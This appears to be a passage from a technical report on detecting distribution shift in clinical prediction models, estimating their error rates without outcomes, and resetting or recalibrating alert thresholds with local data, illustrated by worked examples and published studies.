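Batch tests have the same problem, because data can change without making a model less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their method detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They even found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, where the sixes in one set leaned slightly more to the right.

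*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives four examples using tabular data on hospital readmissions, bank marketing, credit defaults and census records. In each, every standard detector could tell the old data from the new with an AUROC of at least 0.9, yet accuracy fell by less than the paper's limit of about 4.8 percentage points. Accuracy falls only if more cases are of the kinds the model gets wrong, so a population can change a great deal in other ways without lowering it. However, the limit is loose for a rare disease. At a prevalence of 4%, a model could start missing every patient who has the disease and lose at most four percentage points of accuracy.

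Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, created a shift that could not do harm because it left the model's outputs unchanged. The last step of their chest X-ray classifiers adds up features with fixed weights, so some changes to the features cancel out. If the output were simply feature 1 minus feature 2, for example, adding five to both features would not change it. They found changes of this kind for networks with 1,024 features and applied them at several sizes. An MMD test on the features raised an alarm in all six trials, while the same test on the outputs raised none. They also distorted the X-rays in 30 ways, such as by changing the brightness or adding blur. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of these trials and the output test in 52%.

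The output test can detect harmful shifts that the feature test misses. An exploratory part of the study shifted the outputs of two other networks by a constant amount. At the two larger sizes, the shift always triggered the output test and worsened the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The feature test missed all six shifts, including the smaller ones. A hospital that monitored only the features would have investigated the harmless change without detecting these harmful shifts.

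The best warning signal also depends on which harm the hospital cares about. Among the signals that Badea and colleagues compared, the change in average predicted probability best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen. But using it to predict the loss of F1 at a fixed threshold gave 74% more error than assuming the average loss from other kinds of distortion. The study used artificial distortions, and its two main classifiers did not reach the minimum AUROC it had set, so the ranking of signals may not hold in a hospital.

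*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* tested a model that checks on X-rays whether a feeding tube is in the right place. When the images suddenly came from a different manufacturer's equipment, a drift test detected the change, and the alarm was justified because the model's AUROC also fell. But *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that tests for any shift will also raise alarms about harmless ones, and proposes a test for deterioration instead. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes another method, from Amoukou and colleagues, which trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors and raises an alarm when the estimates rise.

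No test of the inputs can reveal pure concept shift, however large the sample. The new treatment in the blood test example halved the PPV without changing the scores, so the PSI would have been zero apart from chance, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and MMD would have detected nothing, and no classifier could have distinguished the new patients from the old. No patient would have looked unfamiliar either. A second model that estimates errors would also miss the change if it had been trained on patients from before the treatment. The hospital needs at least some outcomes, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine a few true outcomes with many predicted ones.

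## Estimating error rates before outcomes are known

A hospital that has no outcomes yet can estimate its error rates from its new patients' scores, but it has to assume what kind of shift has taken place. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated PPV may rise while the real PPV falls.

### Prevalence from the alert rate

Under label shift, sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same, so only the prevalence is unknown. The alert rate, the share of all people that the system flags, is

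alert rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

and solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (alert rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The blood test has a sensitivity of 64% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so it flags about 8% of people when prevalence is 5%. If it starts to flag 11%, the estimated prevalence is (0.11 − 0.05)/(0.64 − 0.05), or about 10%. Of every 1,000 people, the test then flags about 65 cases and 45 non-cases, so the PPV has risen from 40% to 59%.

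If the 11% alert rate comes from 1,000 people, sampling error alone means the true prevalence could plausibly be from about 7% to 13%, and the PPV from 49% to 67%. The formula divides any error in the alert rate by the difference between sensitivity and the false-positive rate, so the estimate is much less precise when the test is weak. With a sensitivity of 20% and a false-positive rate of 15%, an error of one percentage point in the alert rate changes the estimated prevalence by 20 points.

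A faulty machine can produce the same alert rate. Suppose the prevalence is still 5%, but the machine adds about 0.23 to every score. Sensitivity rises to 72% and the false-positive rate to 7.8%, and the test again flags 11% of people. Only 36 of the 110 alerts per 1,000 people are true, so the PPV is 33%. The hospital cannot tell from the alert rate whether its PPV has risen to 59% or fallen to 33%.

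The share of people who score above 0 can help distinguish the rise in prevalence from the faulty machine. It is normally 52%, but would be 55% after the rise in prevalence and 61% with the faulty machine, a difference that 1,000 patients would usually reveal. If the machine instead read 0.5 too low, the test would flag 3.7% of people and the formula would give a prevalence of about −2%, which is impossible and so another warning of a problem.

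### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended the calculation to any number of outcomes. Their method needs only a model's predictions and works as follows. Let C_ij be the share of source cases that belong to class j and that the model puts in class i. Let b_i be the share of new cases that the model puts in class i, and let w_j be the new frequency of class j divided by its old frequency. Under label shift,

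C w = b, and therefore w = C⁻¹ b

For the blood test, this means two equations:

0.032 × w_case + 0.0475 × w_non-case = 0.11

0.018 × w_case + 0.9025 × w_non-case = 0.89

The solution is 2.04 for cases and 0.945 for non-cases. Cases are about twice as common as before, which again gives a prevalence of 10%.

Besides label shift, the method assumes that the source data contain every class that occurs in the new data and that the matrix C is invertible. With two classes, C is invertible as long as sensitivity differs from the false-positive rate. The model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, though Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound that grows as the model gets worse at distinguishing the classes.

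Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that flags 0.1% of X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and flags 5% in January. Suppose the model catches half of the cases and has a false-positive rate of 0.05%, which fits the August figures. The January prevalence is then 9.9%, about twice the 5% that the model flags. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the estimator in 1966.

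The paper by Saerens and colleagues that introduced the prior correction also shows how to estimate the new prevalence from predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. The hospital averages the predicted risks of its new patients and uses the average as a first estimate of the new prevalence. It corrects each patient's risk for that prevalence, averages again, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. The method requires good calibration. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) distinguishes several degrees of calibration, the strictest of which requires the predicted probabilities to be right for every class.

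Prevalence may also change by different amounts in different groups, such as age groups. The hospital can then estimate prevalence separately for each group. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that these estimates are enough to calculate the overall error rate if sensitivity and the false-positive rate within each group have not changed.

### Methods that estimate only accuracy

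Many other methods estimate accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. One of the simplest is average thresholded confidence, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The method needs labelled source cases, unlabelled new ones and the model's confidence in each prediction, such as its highest class probability.

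Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 source images wrong. The team finds the confidence cutoff below which exactly 100 of those images fall, say 0.70. If 180 of 1,000 new images fall below 0.70, the estimated error rate is 18%. The images below the cutoff don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong; only the totals have to match. The method assumes that the totals will also match at the same cutoff on the new data.

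In tests on images and text, Garg and colleagues found that the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) applies the same cutoff step to a score that combines the predictions of two models. Neither version would detect the treatment that halved everyone's risk in the blood test example.

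Another approach uses several neural networks. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how often pairs of networks made the same prediction, which requires no outcomes. They plotted each pair's agreement on the new data against its agreement on the source data, and on many benchmarks the points lay close to a straight line. The networks' accuracies lay close to nearly the same line. A team can therefore fit

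Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b

and put a network's source accuracy into the same equation to predict its new accuracy. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which makes the points fit a line better. For satellite photographs, a was 0.954 and b was −0.121. A network with a source accuracy of 60% would have a predicted accuracy of 55% on the new photographs, while the line through the real accuracies gives 53%.

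The estimates were within about two percentage points of the true accuracy on average where the line fitted well. But on images of cancer tissue, a line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement and 26% of the variation in accuracy. If the line fits agreement poorly, the team at least knows that the accuracy estimate is unreliable. Baek and colleagues found that the two lines coincided only for neural networks. The method also needs several networks, and a hospital that bought a single model doesn't have them. Calibration may matter less for this method than for others. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), rankings based on agreement matched actual performance more closely on a set of cell images (rank correlation of 0.98) than on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects (0.93), even though calibration was much worse on the cell images.

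For a rare disease, even a perfect accuracy estimate is little help in judging the threshold. When the blood test's alert rate rises to 11%, accuracy is about 92% if prevalence has risen and 91% if the machine is faulty, but the PPV is 59% in the first case and 33% in the second.

### Sensitivity and PPV from calibrated scores

If a model's probabilities are calibrated, a hospital can estimate sensitivity, the false-positive rate and PPV at any threshold. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and the average predicted risk is 30% for those flagged and 2% for the other 900. The hospital should expect 30 true alerts, 70 false ones and 18 missed cases. That gives a PPV of 30%, a sensitivity of 63% and a false-positive rate of 7.4%.

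Models are seldom calibrated for every kind of patient, so a new mix of patients can make the estimate wrong. For example, patients with a predicted risk of 30% might have an actual risk of 20% if they are under 65 and 40% if they are older. If half of these patients in the source data are older, the prediction is right on average. At a new hospital where 80% are older, the average risk among patients with the same prediction would be 36%.

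Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct for this with a method called PAPE. They train a classifier to tell new patients from source patients. If it gives a source patient a probability h of being new, her weight is

weight = (number of source patients / number of new patients) × h/(1 − h)

The team gives larger weights to kinds of patient that have become more common. In the example, older patients get a weight of 1.6 and younger ones 0.4. The team then recalibrates the model on the weighted source patients, which changes a predicted probability of 30% to 36%. It uses the corrected probabilities to estimate the error rates and leaves the alerts unchanged.

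Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on models that predicted facts such as income or employment from US census records. They estimated the models' performance on 36,557 batches of 2,000 records each and compared the estimates with their actual performance. In the table, an error of 1 equals the standard deviation that chance alone would produce in a batch of that size. F1 combines PPV and sensitivity.

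| Method | Error for accuracy | Error for AUROC | Error for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing has changed | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Calibrated scores without weights | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Importance weighting uses the same weights but applies them directly to the known outcomes of the source patients. Average thresholded confidence, which was not designed to estimate AUROC or F1, did worse on both than assuming no change. PAPE had the smallest errors, but its lead over the two simpler methods with errors below 1.1 was modest. Three of the four researchers work at NannyML, a company that makes monitoring software. In a separate study with synthetic data, *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen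 and colleagues (2025) found that averaging a model's confidence often beat more complex estimators, but the ranking depended heavily on the case.

PAPE fails under concept shift. It also has no basis for an estimate if the new patients include types absent from the source data, because there are no similar source patients to reweight. The weights become harder to estimate as the number of inputs grows, so the method suits tables of patient data with few variables better than images.

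For images, *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a network's confidence separately for each class. A network that has seen few diseased patients tends to be underconfident about disease and overconfident about health, and a single adjustment for both can widen the gap. The paper's tool, MOVAL, sets each adjustment so that the estimated performance for that class matches the real performance on source images. It can estimate sensitivity and PPV as well as accuracy. On real-world classification tasks, its estimation errors were 43% smaller than those of earlier methods. However, the adjustments are based on source images, so they could be wrong for images from a new scanner.

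### Why unlabelled data cannot identify accuracy

In the faulty-machine example, the full range of scores revealed the problem, but sometimes it can't. Suppose the blood test's scores have exactly the distribution that label shift to 10% prevalence would produce. A covariate shift, with more high-scoring people but the same risk at each score, could have produced the same distribution.

| | If it was label shift | If it was covariate shift |
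|---|---|---|
| Alert rate | 11% | 11% |
| Prevalence | 10% | 7% |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 73% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 6.6% |
| PPV | 59% | 44% |
| Real risk at the threshold | 29% | 16% |

A hospital that wants to act at a risk of 16% should lower its threshold under label shift and leave it unchanged under covariate shift. Data from more unlabelled patients would not help it tell which shift has occurred, because both predict the same distribution of scores. The repeated averaging that Saerens and colleagues proposed gives a prevalence of 7% at the first step, which is correct under covariate shift, but its estimate then rises to 10%, which is correct under label shift.

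Garg and colleagues proved that even with perfect knowledge of the source data and the new inputs, nobody can identify the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier unless some assumption determines the outcome probability for every input. If two sets of outcome probabilities both fit the data, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other. Therefore, no method can work for every kind of shift. Assuming covariate shift is sufficient if the new inputs all have counterparts in the source data, and assuming label shift is sufficient if the classes are distinguishable.

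The same limit applies to thresholds. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that may return several possible labels for one input and must include the right label for a fixed share of each class. Its argument also applies to an alert that must catch 90% of cases. Unlabelled data show how many patients have low scores, but not how many of those patients are cases. If many are, the threshold has to be low. A hospital without outcomes would have to choose the low threshold to be safe, and would flag many people unnecessarily if few low-scoring patients were cases.

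Some researchers look for weaker assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the outcome and a few of the inputs to shift together. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with a change in population that coincides with faulty data, as when a hospital buys rural practices whose records use different units. These methods cover more situations, but a hospital still can't use unlabelled data to confirm that its own situation is one of them.

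### Tests for harmful shifts

A hospital may only need to know whether a model's accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable amount. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this. The method computes 12 signals for each case, including the maximum softmax probability and the energy score, and uses labelled source data to train a second model that predicts from them whether the classifier is right. The average of those predictions estimates the classifier's accuracy. The test starts from the assumption that accuracy on the new data has fallen by more than a chosen margin. It declares the classifier suitable only if the estimates are strong evidence against this assumption, and otherwise returns "inconclusive".

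The dangerous mistake is to approve a classifier that has become worse. With a margin of zero and a 5% significance level, the filter made that mistake in 1.8% of cases on satellite photographs from new settings and in 3.1% on cell images. Across nearly 29,000 trials with satellite photographs, it never approved a classifier whose accuracy had fallen by more than three percentage points. It approved more than 80% of those whose accuracy had risen by more than three points but often returned "inconclusive" when the rise was smaller.

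The filter tests only accuracy and covers only covariate shift. Its stated error rate also depends on the second model being calibrated on the new data, which nobody can check without outcomes. Pouget and colleagues therefore suggest occasionally labelling a small sample and using it to adjust the margin. For example, if the second model overestimates accuracy by one point on the source data and by four on the new data, a margin of three points should shrink to zero. They did not apply this adjustment in their main experiments.

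A hospital that repeats an ordinary statistical test every day will eventually get a false alarm. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using confidence limits that hold at all times simultaneously. Its test raises an alarm when a second model's estimates of the first model's errors exceed a cutoff too often. The second model can be quite poor. In experiments on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health data, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, yet usually at least three-quarters of the cases above the cutoff had large errors. It found between 40% and 90% of all cases with large errors. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the estimates for cases with small errors do not start to exceed the cutoff more often.

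*When to Trust a PFN* combines a test for any shift with a check for a drop in the model's confidence, and raises an alarm only if both respond. This increased the share of harmless shifts that correctly triggered no alarm from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77% on average. The combined test detected at least 89% of the harmful shifts in cancer-tissue images, but only 29% of those in a set of heart-disease records.

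*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports that its method's estimates and shift detection are 30% to 70% better than those of competing methods, with the largest gains on the more harmful shifts. It counts any rise in average prediction error as harmful, so the result does not show how well the method would detect a fall in sensitivity at a particular threshold. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* proves that its test has low power against one class of harmful shifts, so a hospital can't treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the model still works.

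A few outcomes can help distinguish between explanations that fit the unlabelled data equally well. If a doctor reviewed 50 randomly chosen alerts from the blood test, about 30 would be true after a rise in prevalence and about 16 with the faulty machine, a gap large enough that the two would seldom be mistaken for each other by chance. Telling label shift from covariate shift would take about 200 alerts, since the PPVs of 59% and 44% are closer together. Reviewing alerts doesn't reveal missed cases, so to estimate sensitivity the hospital also needs outcomes for some people the test did not flag. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) shows how to combine such a sample with unlabelled data to estimate sensitivity, the false-positive rate and the AUROC under covariate shift.

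## Resetting the threshold with local data

Once a hospital knows the outcomes of some of its own patients, it can measure the system's errors and also repair the system by moving the threshold, correcting the scores or retraining the model. The right choice depends on which part of the system the shift has affected.

### What each repair changes

The smallest repair is to change the threshold but not the scores. This can restore a target sensitivity or alert rate, but a doctor who reads a score of 10% as a 10% risk may still be wrong.

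Correcting the intercept adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds:

logit p' = a + logit p

Here p is the old score, p' is the corrected one, and logit p means log(p/(1 − p)). With the intercept of 0.81 found for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the correction has the same effect for a surgeon who acts at a 10% risk as lowering her threshold on the old score to 4.7%. Unlike a new threshold, which suits only the decision for which the hospital chose it, the corrected scores also work for a colleague who prefers to act at 5% or 20%.

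If the scores are also too extreme or too timid, the hospital can fit a slope as well:

logit p' = a + b × logit p

With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a score of 90% becomes 75% and a score of 10% becomes 25%. Platt scaling fits the same kind of line to a model's raw scores. Isotonic regression replaces the line with a step function that can have any shape as long as it never decreases.

Temperature scaling, a common method for neural networks, divides the logits by a single number T before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. With two classes, this is the line above with a = 0 and b = 1/T. A probability of 50% therefore stays at 50%, and temperature scaling can't change any decision made at that threshold. It also can't correct a model like ADNEX, whose scores were nearly all too low.

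Retraining refits part or all of the model. It needs the most data, and the hospital then has to choose and validate a threshold for what is in effect a new model.

### Why recalibration cannot improve the ranking

As long as b is positive, the corrected scores rank patients in the same order as the old ones, so any threshold on the new scale flags exactly the same patients as some threshold on the old scale. The AUROC and the set of operating points the hospital can choose from stay the same. Isotonic regression can give two patients the same score, but it never reverses their order.

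Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Agreement*, show this with a system that helps people build biomedical databases. Eight language models picked out possible names of diseases, genes and chemicals in documents, and each name's score was the number of models that agreed on it. At a threshold meant to give a PPV of 95%, the raw count selected 293 names, 14 of them wrong. Recalibrating the count with Platt scaling or isotonic regression selected the same 293. A new model that also used features such as the length of each name selected 1,340 at a PPV of 94%, because it ranked the names differently.

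A hospital can estimate in advance how much a new threshold could achieve. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and guessing gives 0.5. If the scores of cases and non-cases follow two bell curves of equal width, the highest balanced accuracy that any threshold can reach is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC)/√2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.92 allows 0.84, and an AUROC of 0.70 allows only 0.64. Real scores follow bell curves only roughly, so the formula is a guide and not a limit.

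### Misplaced thresholds and poor rankings

In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, Kutlu and Çolak (2026) trained nine neural networks to detect abnormal heart sounds in children and tested them unchanged on two other collections. One contained 1,000 recordings made under a single protocol, and the other mixed recordings from several sources, mostly of adults, made with different equipment. To separate the two kinds of failure, they compared three thresholds: the default of 0.5, the one that maximised Youden's index on the children's recordings, and the one that maximised it on each new collection, which can only be found using that collection's labels.

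These are the balanced accuracies of three of the networks on the single-protocol collection:

| Network | Default threshold | Threshold from the children's data | Best possible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-MLP | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.902 |
| Hybrid-KAN | 0.503 | 0.514 | 0.906 |
| PCG-MambaConformer | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.967 |

Hybrid-MLP missed almost every abnormal recording at the default threshold but caught 82% of them at the best threshold, with a specificity of 98.5%, so it was already ranking the recordings well. The threshold from the children's data gave a reasonable balance of sensitivity and specificity for only one of the nine networks, PCG-MambaConformer, which Kutlu and Çolak had designed.

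On the mixed collection, the networks failed because they ranked cases poorly. Even the best possible threshold raised balanced accuracy by only 0.022 on average. The network with the highest AUROC there, 0.738, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.679, close to the 0.67 that the bell-curve formula gives for that AUROC.

Both failures can occur in the same collection. One network detected 92.5% of the single-protocol recordings with aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve with a loud murmur, but only 5.5% of those with mitral valve prolapse, which is harder to hear. Its AUROC for prolapse was 0.52, so with a lower threshold it would have flagged healthy people about as readily as people with prolapse.

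Partial retraining might fix poor discrimination, which a new threshold can't. PCG-MambaConformer had an AUROC of only 0.601 on the mixed collection. When Kutlu and Çolak fitted a new logistic regression to the model's features using that collection's labels, the AUROC rose to 0.925. That figure may be optimistic, because the recordings have no patient identifiers and the same person's recordings may be in both the training and test sets.

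Aydın, Usta and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Only Transportability of Engineered ECG Features for Healthy-Versus-Myocardial Infarction Classification*, tested models that detect heart attacks from electrocardiograms. They moved models in both directions between a hospital's recordings and PTB-XL, a large public collection. Going from the hospital to PTB-XL, the threshold failed, while in the other direction the failure was mostly in ranking. The best model trained at the hospital had an AUROC of 0.774 on PTB-XL but caught only 16% of the heart attacks there, with a specificity of 99.6%. Lowering its threshold from 0.15 to 0.05 raised sensitivity to 41% and balanced accuracy from 0.580 to 0.682, but reduced specificity by about four points. Since 0.05 was the lowest threshold they tried, a still lower one might have done better, and the formula suggests that a balanced accuracy of about 0.70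 was possible.

In the other direction, the best balanced accuracy rose only from 0.632 to 0.640, and the two figures come from different models. The model that scored 0.632 had an AUROC of 0.635, so changing its threshold could improve balanced accuracy only a little. Aydın and colleagues chose the new thresholds using labels from the target recordings, apparently the same recordings they used to report the results, so both gains are probably slightly overstated.

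Heart attacks made up 11% of the hospital's recordings and 37% of those in PTB-XL, but this difference alone can't explain the misplaced threshold. Balanced accuracy depends only on sensitivity and specificity, which label shift doesn't change, so the scores must have shifted within one or both classes. One possible reason is that PTB-XL counts old heart attacks as cases, while the hospital's patients had come in with chest pain.

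### A small gain for glaucoma

In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) tested a repair that a clinic could carry out, because they chose the new threshold on a small local sample and tested it on other images. They trained 45 networks on photographs of the back of the eye from three public datasets. The average network had an AUROC of 0.913 on new images from its own dataset and 0.702 on the other two. On those two datasets, its specificity at the old threshold fell from 87% to 51%.

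They then used 10% of the images from the new dataset, between 48 and 70 photographs, to choose a new threshold by Youden's index. They tested it on the remaining 90% and repeated the process with 200 random splits.

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 73% | 61% |
| Specificity | 51% | 67% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.616 | 0.639 |

The 95% confidence interval for the change in balanced accuracy was −0.014 to 0.061, so there may have been no real gain. Using more local images hardly helped, and tuning on 30% of them gave a balanced accuracy of 0.645. At an AUROC of 0.702, the bell-curve formula gives a maximum balanced accuracy of 0.65, which suggests that the new thresholds were already about as good as the ranking allowed.

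In 1,000 people of whom 3% have glaucoma, the new threshold would produce about 159 fewer false alarms and miss three or four more cases. It would therefore be an improvement for a clinic where a missed case is less than about 45 times as bad as a false alarm.

Some of the old thresholds were poor even before the move. Of the 15 networks trained on one dataset, 13 separated its validation images perfectly, so many thresholds tied for best and the choice among them was arbitrary. Across all 45 networks, the chosen thresholds ranged from 0.08 to 0.95.

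Changing the training improved the ranking, which a new threshold cannot do. When Rahman and colleagues varied the colours of the training images more widely, or matched the colours of every photograph to a common reference, the AUROC on other datasets rose to about 0.755. Neither method needed labels from the new dataset. Nothing worked on a fourth dataset, where the AUROC was about 0.5, a new threshold made no difference, and even networks trained on that dataset performed close to chance. Its labels were also almost unrelated to the optic disc proportions that doctors use to recognise glaucoma, so the labels may be at fault.

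### Repairs fitted to the wrong patients

Recalibration also requires data from the right population. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) tested temperature scaling on nine classifiers that detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. They chose the temperature on held-out images from the training pool and measured calibration on the collection's official test set. To calculate the expected calibration error, they sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaged the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct predictions.

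Temperature scaling reduced the average calibration error only from 0.172 to 0.169, and it made calibration worse in 9 of 26 runs. The official test set differed from the training pool in ways the collection's records do not explain. A classifier could distinguish normal X-rays from the two sets with an AUROC of 0.90. The chosen temperatures corrected the models' confidence on the training pool, which was a poor guide to their confidence on other data.

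Thresholds chosen on the held-out training images had the same problem. They gave a balanced accuracy of 0.787 on the test set, compared with 0.870 for the best possible thresholds.

### Matching scores without outcomes

A hospital that has no outcome data yet can match quantiles. If the threshold flagged 8% of patients in the source data, the hospital sets its own threshold to flag 8% of its patients. This works perfectly when only the measurement has changed. If a machine adds 0.5 to every blood-test score, matching raises the threshold from 1.645 to 2.145 and restores the original sensitivity of 64% and false-positive rate of 5%.

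Quantile matching fails when more people are ill. Suppose the machine works properly but prevalence has doubled from 5% to 10%. The test should now flag 11% of people. Quantile matching removes the extra alerts, as if they were errors, by raising the threshold to about 1.90. Sensitivity falls from 64% to 54%, and the risk at the threshold rises from 16% to 40%. A clinic that wanted to keep acting at a 16% risk should have lowered its threshold to 1.27. During an epidemic, quantile matching would keep the number of alerts constant while the number of missed patients grew, and a dashboard that showed only the alert rate would look normal.

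Vangala and colleagues tried a variant that flags a share of patients equal to the assumed prevalence in the new setting. It raised balanced accuracy from 0.787 to 0.863, close to the best possible 0.870, without using individual labels. They do not recommend it as a general rule, because it needs a credible estimate of prevalence from another source.

The gain also probably came with lower sensitivity, a trade-off many doctors would refuse. At the thresholds from the training pool, the classifiers had an average sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 60%. If the variant flagged 62.5% of the images, the share that showed pneumonia, it produced as many false alarms as missed cases. A balanced accuracy of 0.863 then implies a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 83%. The system would have missed about 10% of children with pneumonia, up from about 3%.

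Calibration methods that need no local outcomes are most appealing where outcomes are expensive to measure. In *Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk*, Shamai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) developed a model that estimates the result of a genomic test from ordinary tissue slides. The test costs about $4,000, and only about 5% of eligible patients in India receive it, so the researchers adapted the model to new groups of patients with a calibration method that needs no local genomic results. Any such method relies on an assumption about how the new patients differ from the old ones, and a hospital should check that assumption against at least a few real test results.

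### How many patients a new threshold takes

To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

true cases. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five points, that is 3.84 × 0.09/0.0025, or about 138 cases. At a prevalence of 3%, the hospital has to follow about 4,600 patients to find them. A ward that admits 20 patients a day would need almost eight months. Halving the margin takes four times as many patients.

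The ward can estimate the false-positive rate much faster because non-cases are common. Measuring a rate of 5% to within two percentage points takes about 456 non-cases, which the ward would see in less than a month.

Since sensitivity depends only on true cases, the hospital can save time by searching its recent records for 138 confirmed cases and running the model on them. Doctors must have identified these cases independently of the alert. If the alert led doctors to many of them, the sensitivity estimate will be too high.

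An intercept correction can be useful with fewer cases because it estimates a single number for all patients. Its standard error is at least one divided by the square root of the number of cases, or 0.18 with 30 cases. If the corrected risk is 10%, the true risk could then be anywhere from about 7% to 14%. This is still better than using a score that is wrong by a factor of two.

### Separate samples and subgroups

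The 138 cases are enough to check a threshold the hospital has already chosen. If the hospital also uses them to choose the threshold, the result will look too good, so it needs a second group of cases to choose it with.

Cao and colleagues tested small tuning samples by moving their biomedical name-finding model to new collections and resetting its threshold for a PPV of 95%, using 25, 50 or 100 labelled documents. On a collection of disease names, the reset raised the share of correct names the model found among the candidates from 10% to about 70%. But a threshold that just reaches 95% in a small sample often does so partly by luck, and the model's PPV on the remaining documents was 89% to 92%.

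The reset failed on a collection of gene names, a type the model had not seen in training. The old threshold had selected 280 names with a PPV of 77%. The thresholds chosen on 100 documents selected nine names on average, with a mean PPV of 54%. Cao and colleagues advise users to measure the PPV on a separate set of local documents before relying on any new threshold.

Setting thresholds for subgroups requires much more data. At the Tufts hospitals, Epic's sepsis model missed most of the cases in patients under 34, but only 0.7% of those patients had sepsis, so a hospital would need about 19,700 such patients to find 138 cases. Few hospitals could set a reliable threshold for that group alone. They can still report the model's sensitivity for the group, with a wide confidence interval, to show that an acceptable overall figure may not apply to everyone.

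### Whether each site should have its own threshold

A threshold shared across sites can be badly wrong even when the model still ranks people well at each site, which is the case for setting thresholds locally. Duta, Kariuki and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the generalisability of region-naïve machine learning algorithms*, studied models that recognise epilepsy from eight questions about a person's seizures. They trained a separate model at each of five sites in South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda, Kenya and Ghana. The median AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.94 at a model's own site to 0.91 at the others.

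The effect of the threshold varied far more. When Duta and colleagues raised it from 20% to 80%, the Kenyan model's loss of accuracy at other sites fell from 0.38 to 0.05, while the Ugandan model's loss rose from 0.06 to 0.19. They recommend some validation at every site and suggest that checking the threshold, or correcting only the intercept, may sometimes be enough. However, six of the eight questions counted towards epilepsy in some sites' models and against it in others, and neither step can correct that.

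One objection to local thresholds is that two patients with the same score may receive different care. Whether this is unfair depends on why the thresholds differ. The same score meant different things on different Swiss mammography machines, and women scanned on one type were worse off under the common threshold. But if a hospital raises its threshold because it has too few nurses, some of its patients will go without an alert that people at the same risk would receive elsewhere.

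Equal treatment could also mean either the same sensitivity at every clinic or the same risk at the threshold, and clinics with different prevalences can't have both. If two such clinics share a threshold for the blood test, they catch the same share of their cases but act at different risks. If the clinic with the lower prevalence raises its threshold to act at the same risk as the other, it misses more of its cases. A health service could reasonably agree on the risk at which doctors should act and let each site recalibrate its scores, so that the same standard applies to every patient, but it would have to accept that some sites catch a smaller share of their cases.

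Local thresholds also make sites harder to compare. If one hospital flags 8% of its patients and another flags 12%, the difference may come from the patients or from the thresholds. Hospitals can solve this fairly easily by storing their scores and calculating their error rates at a common reference threshold that isn't used to trigger alerts.

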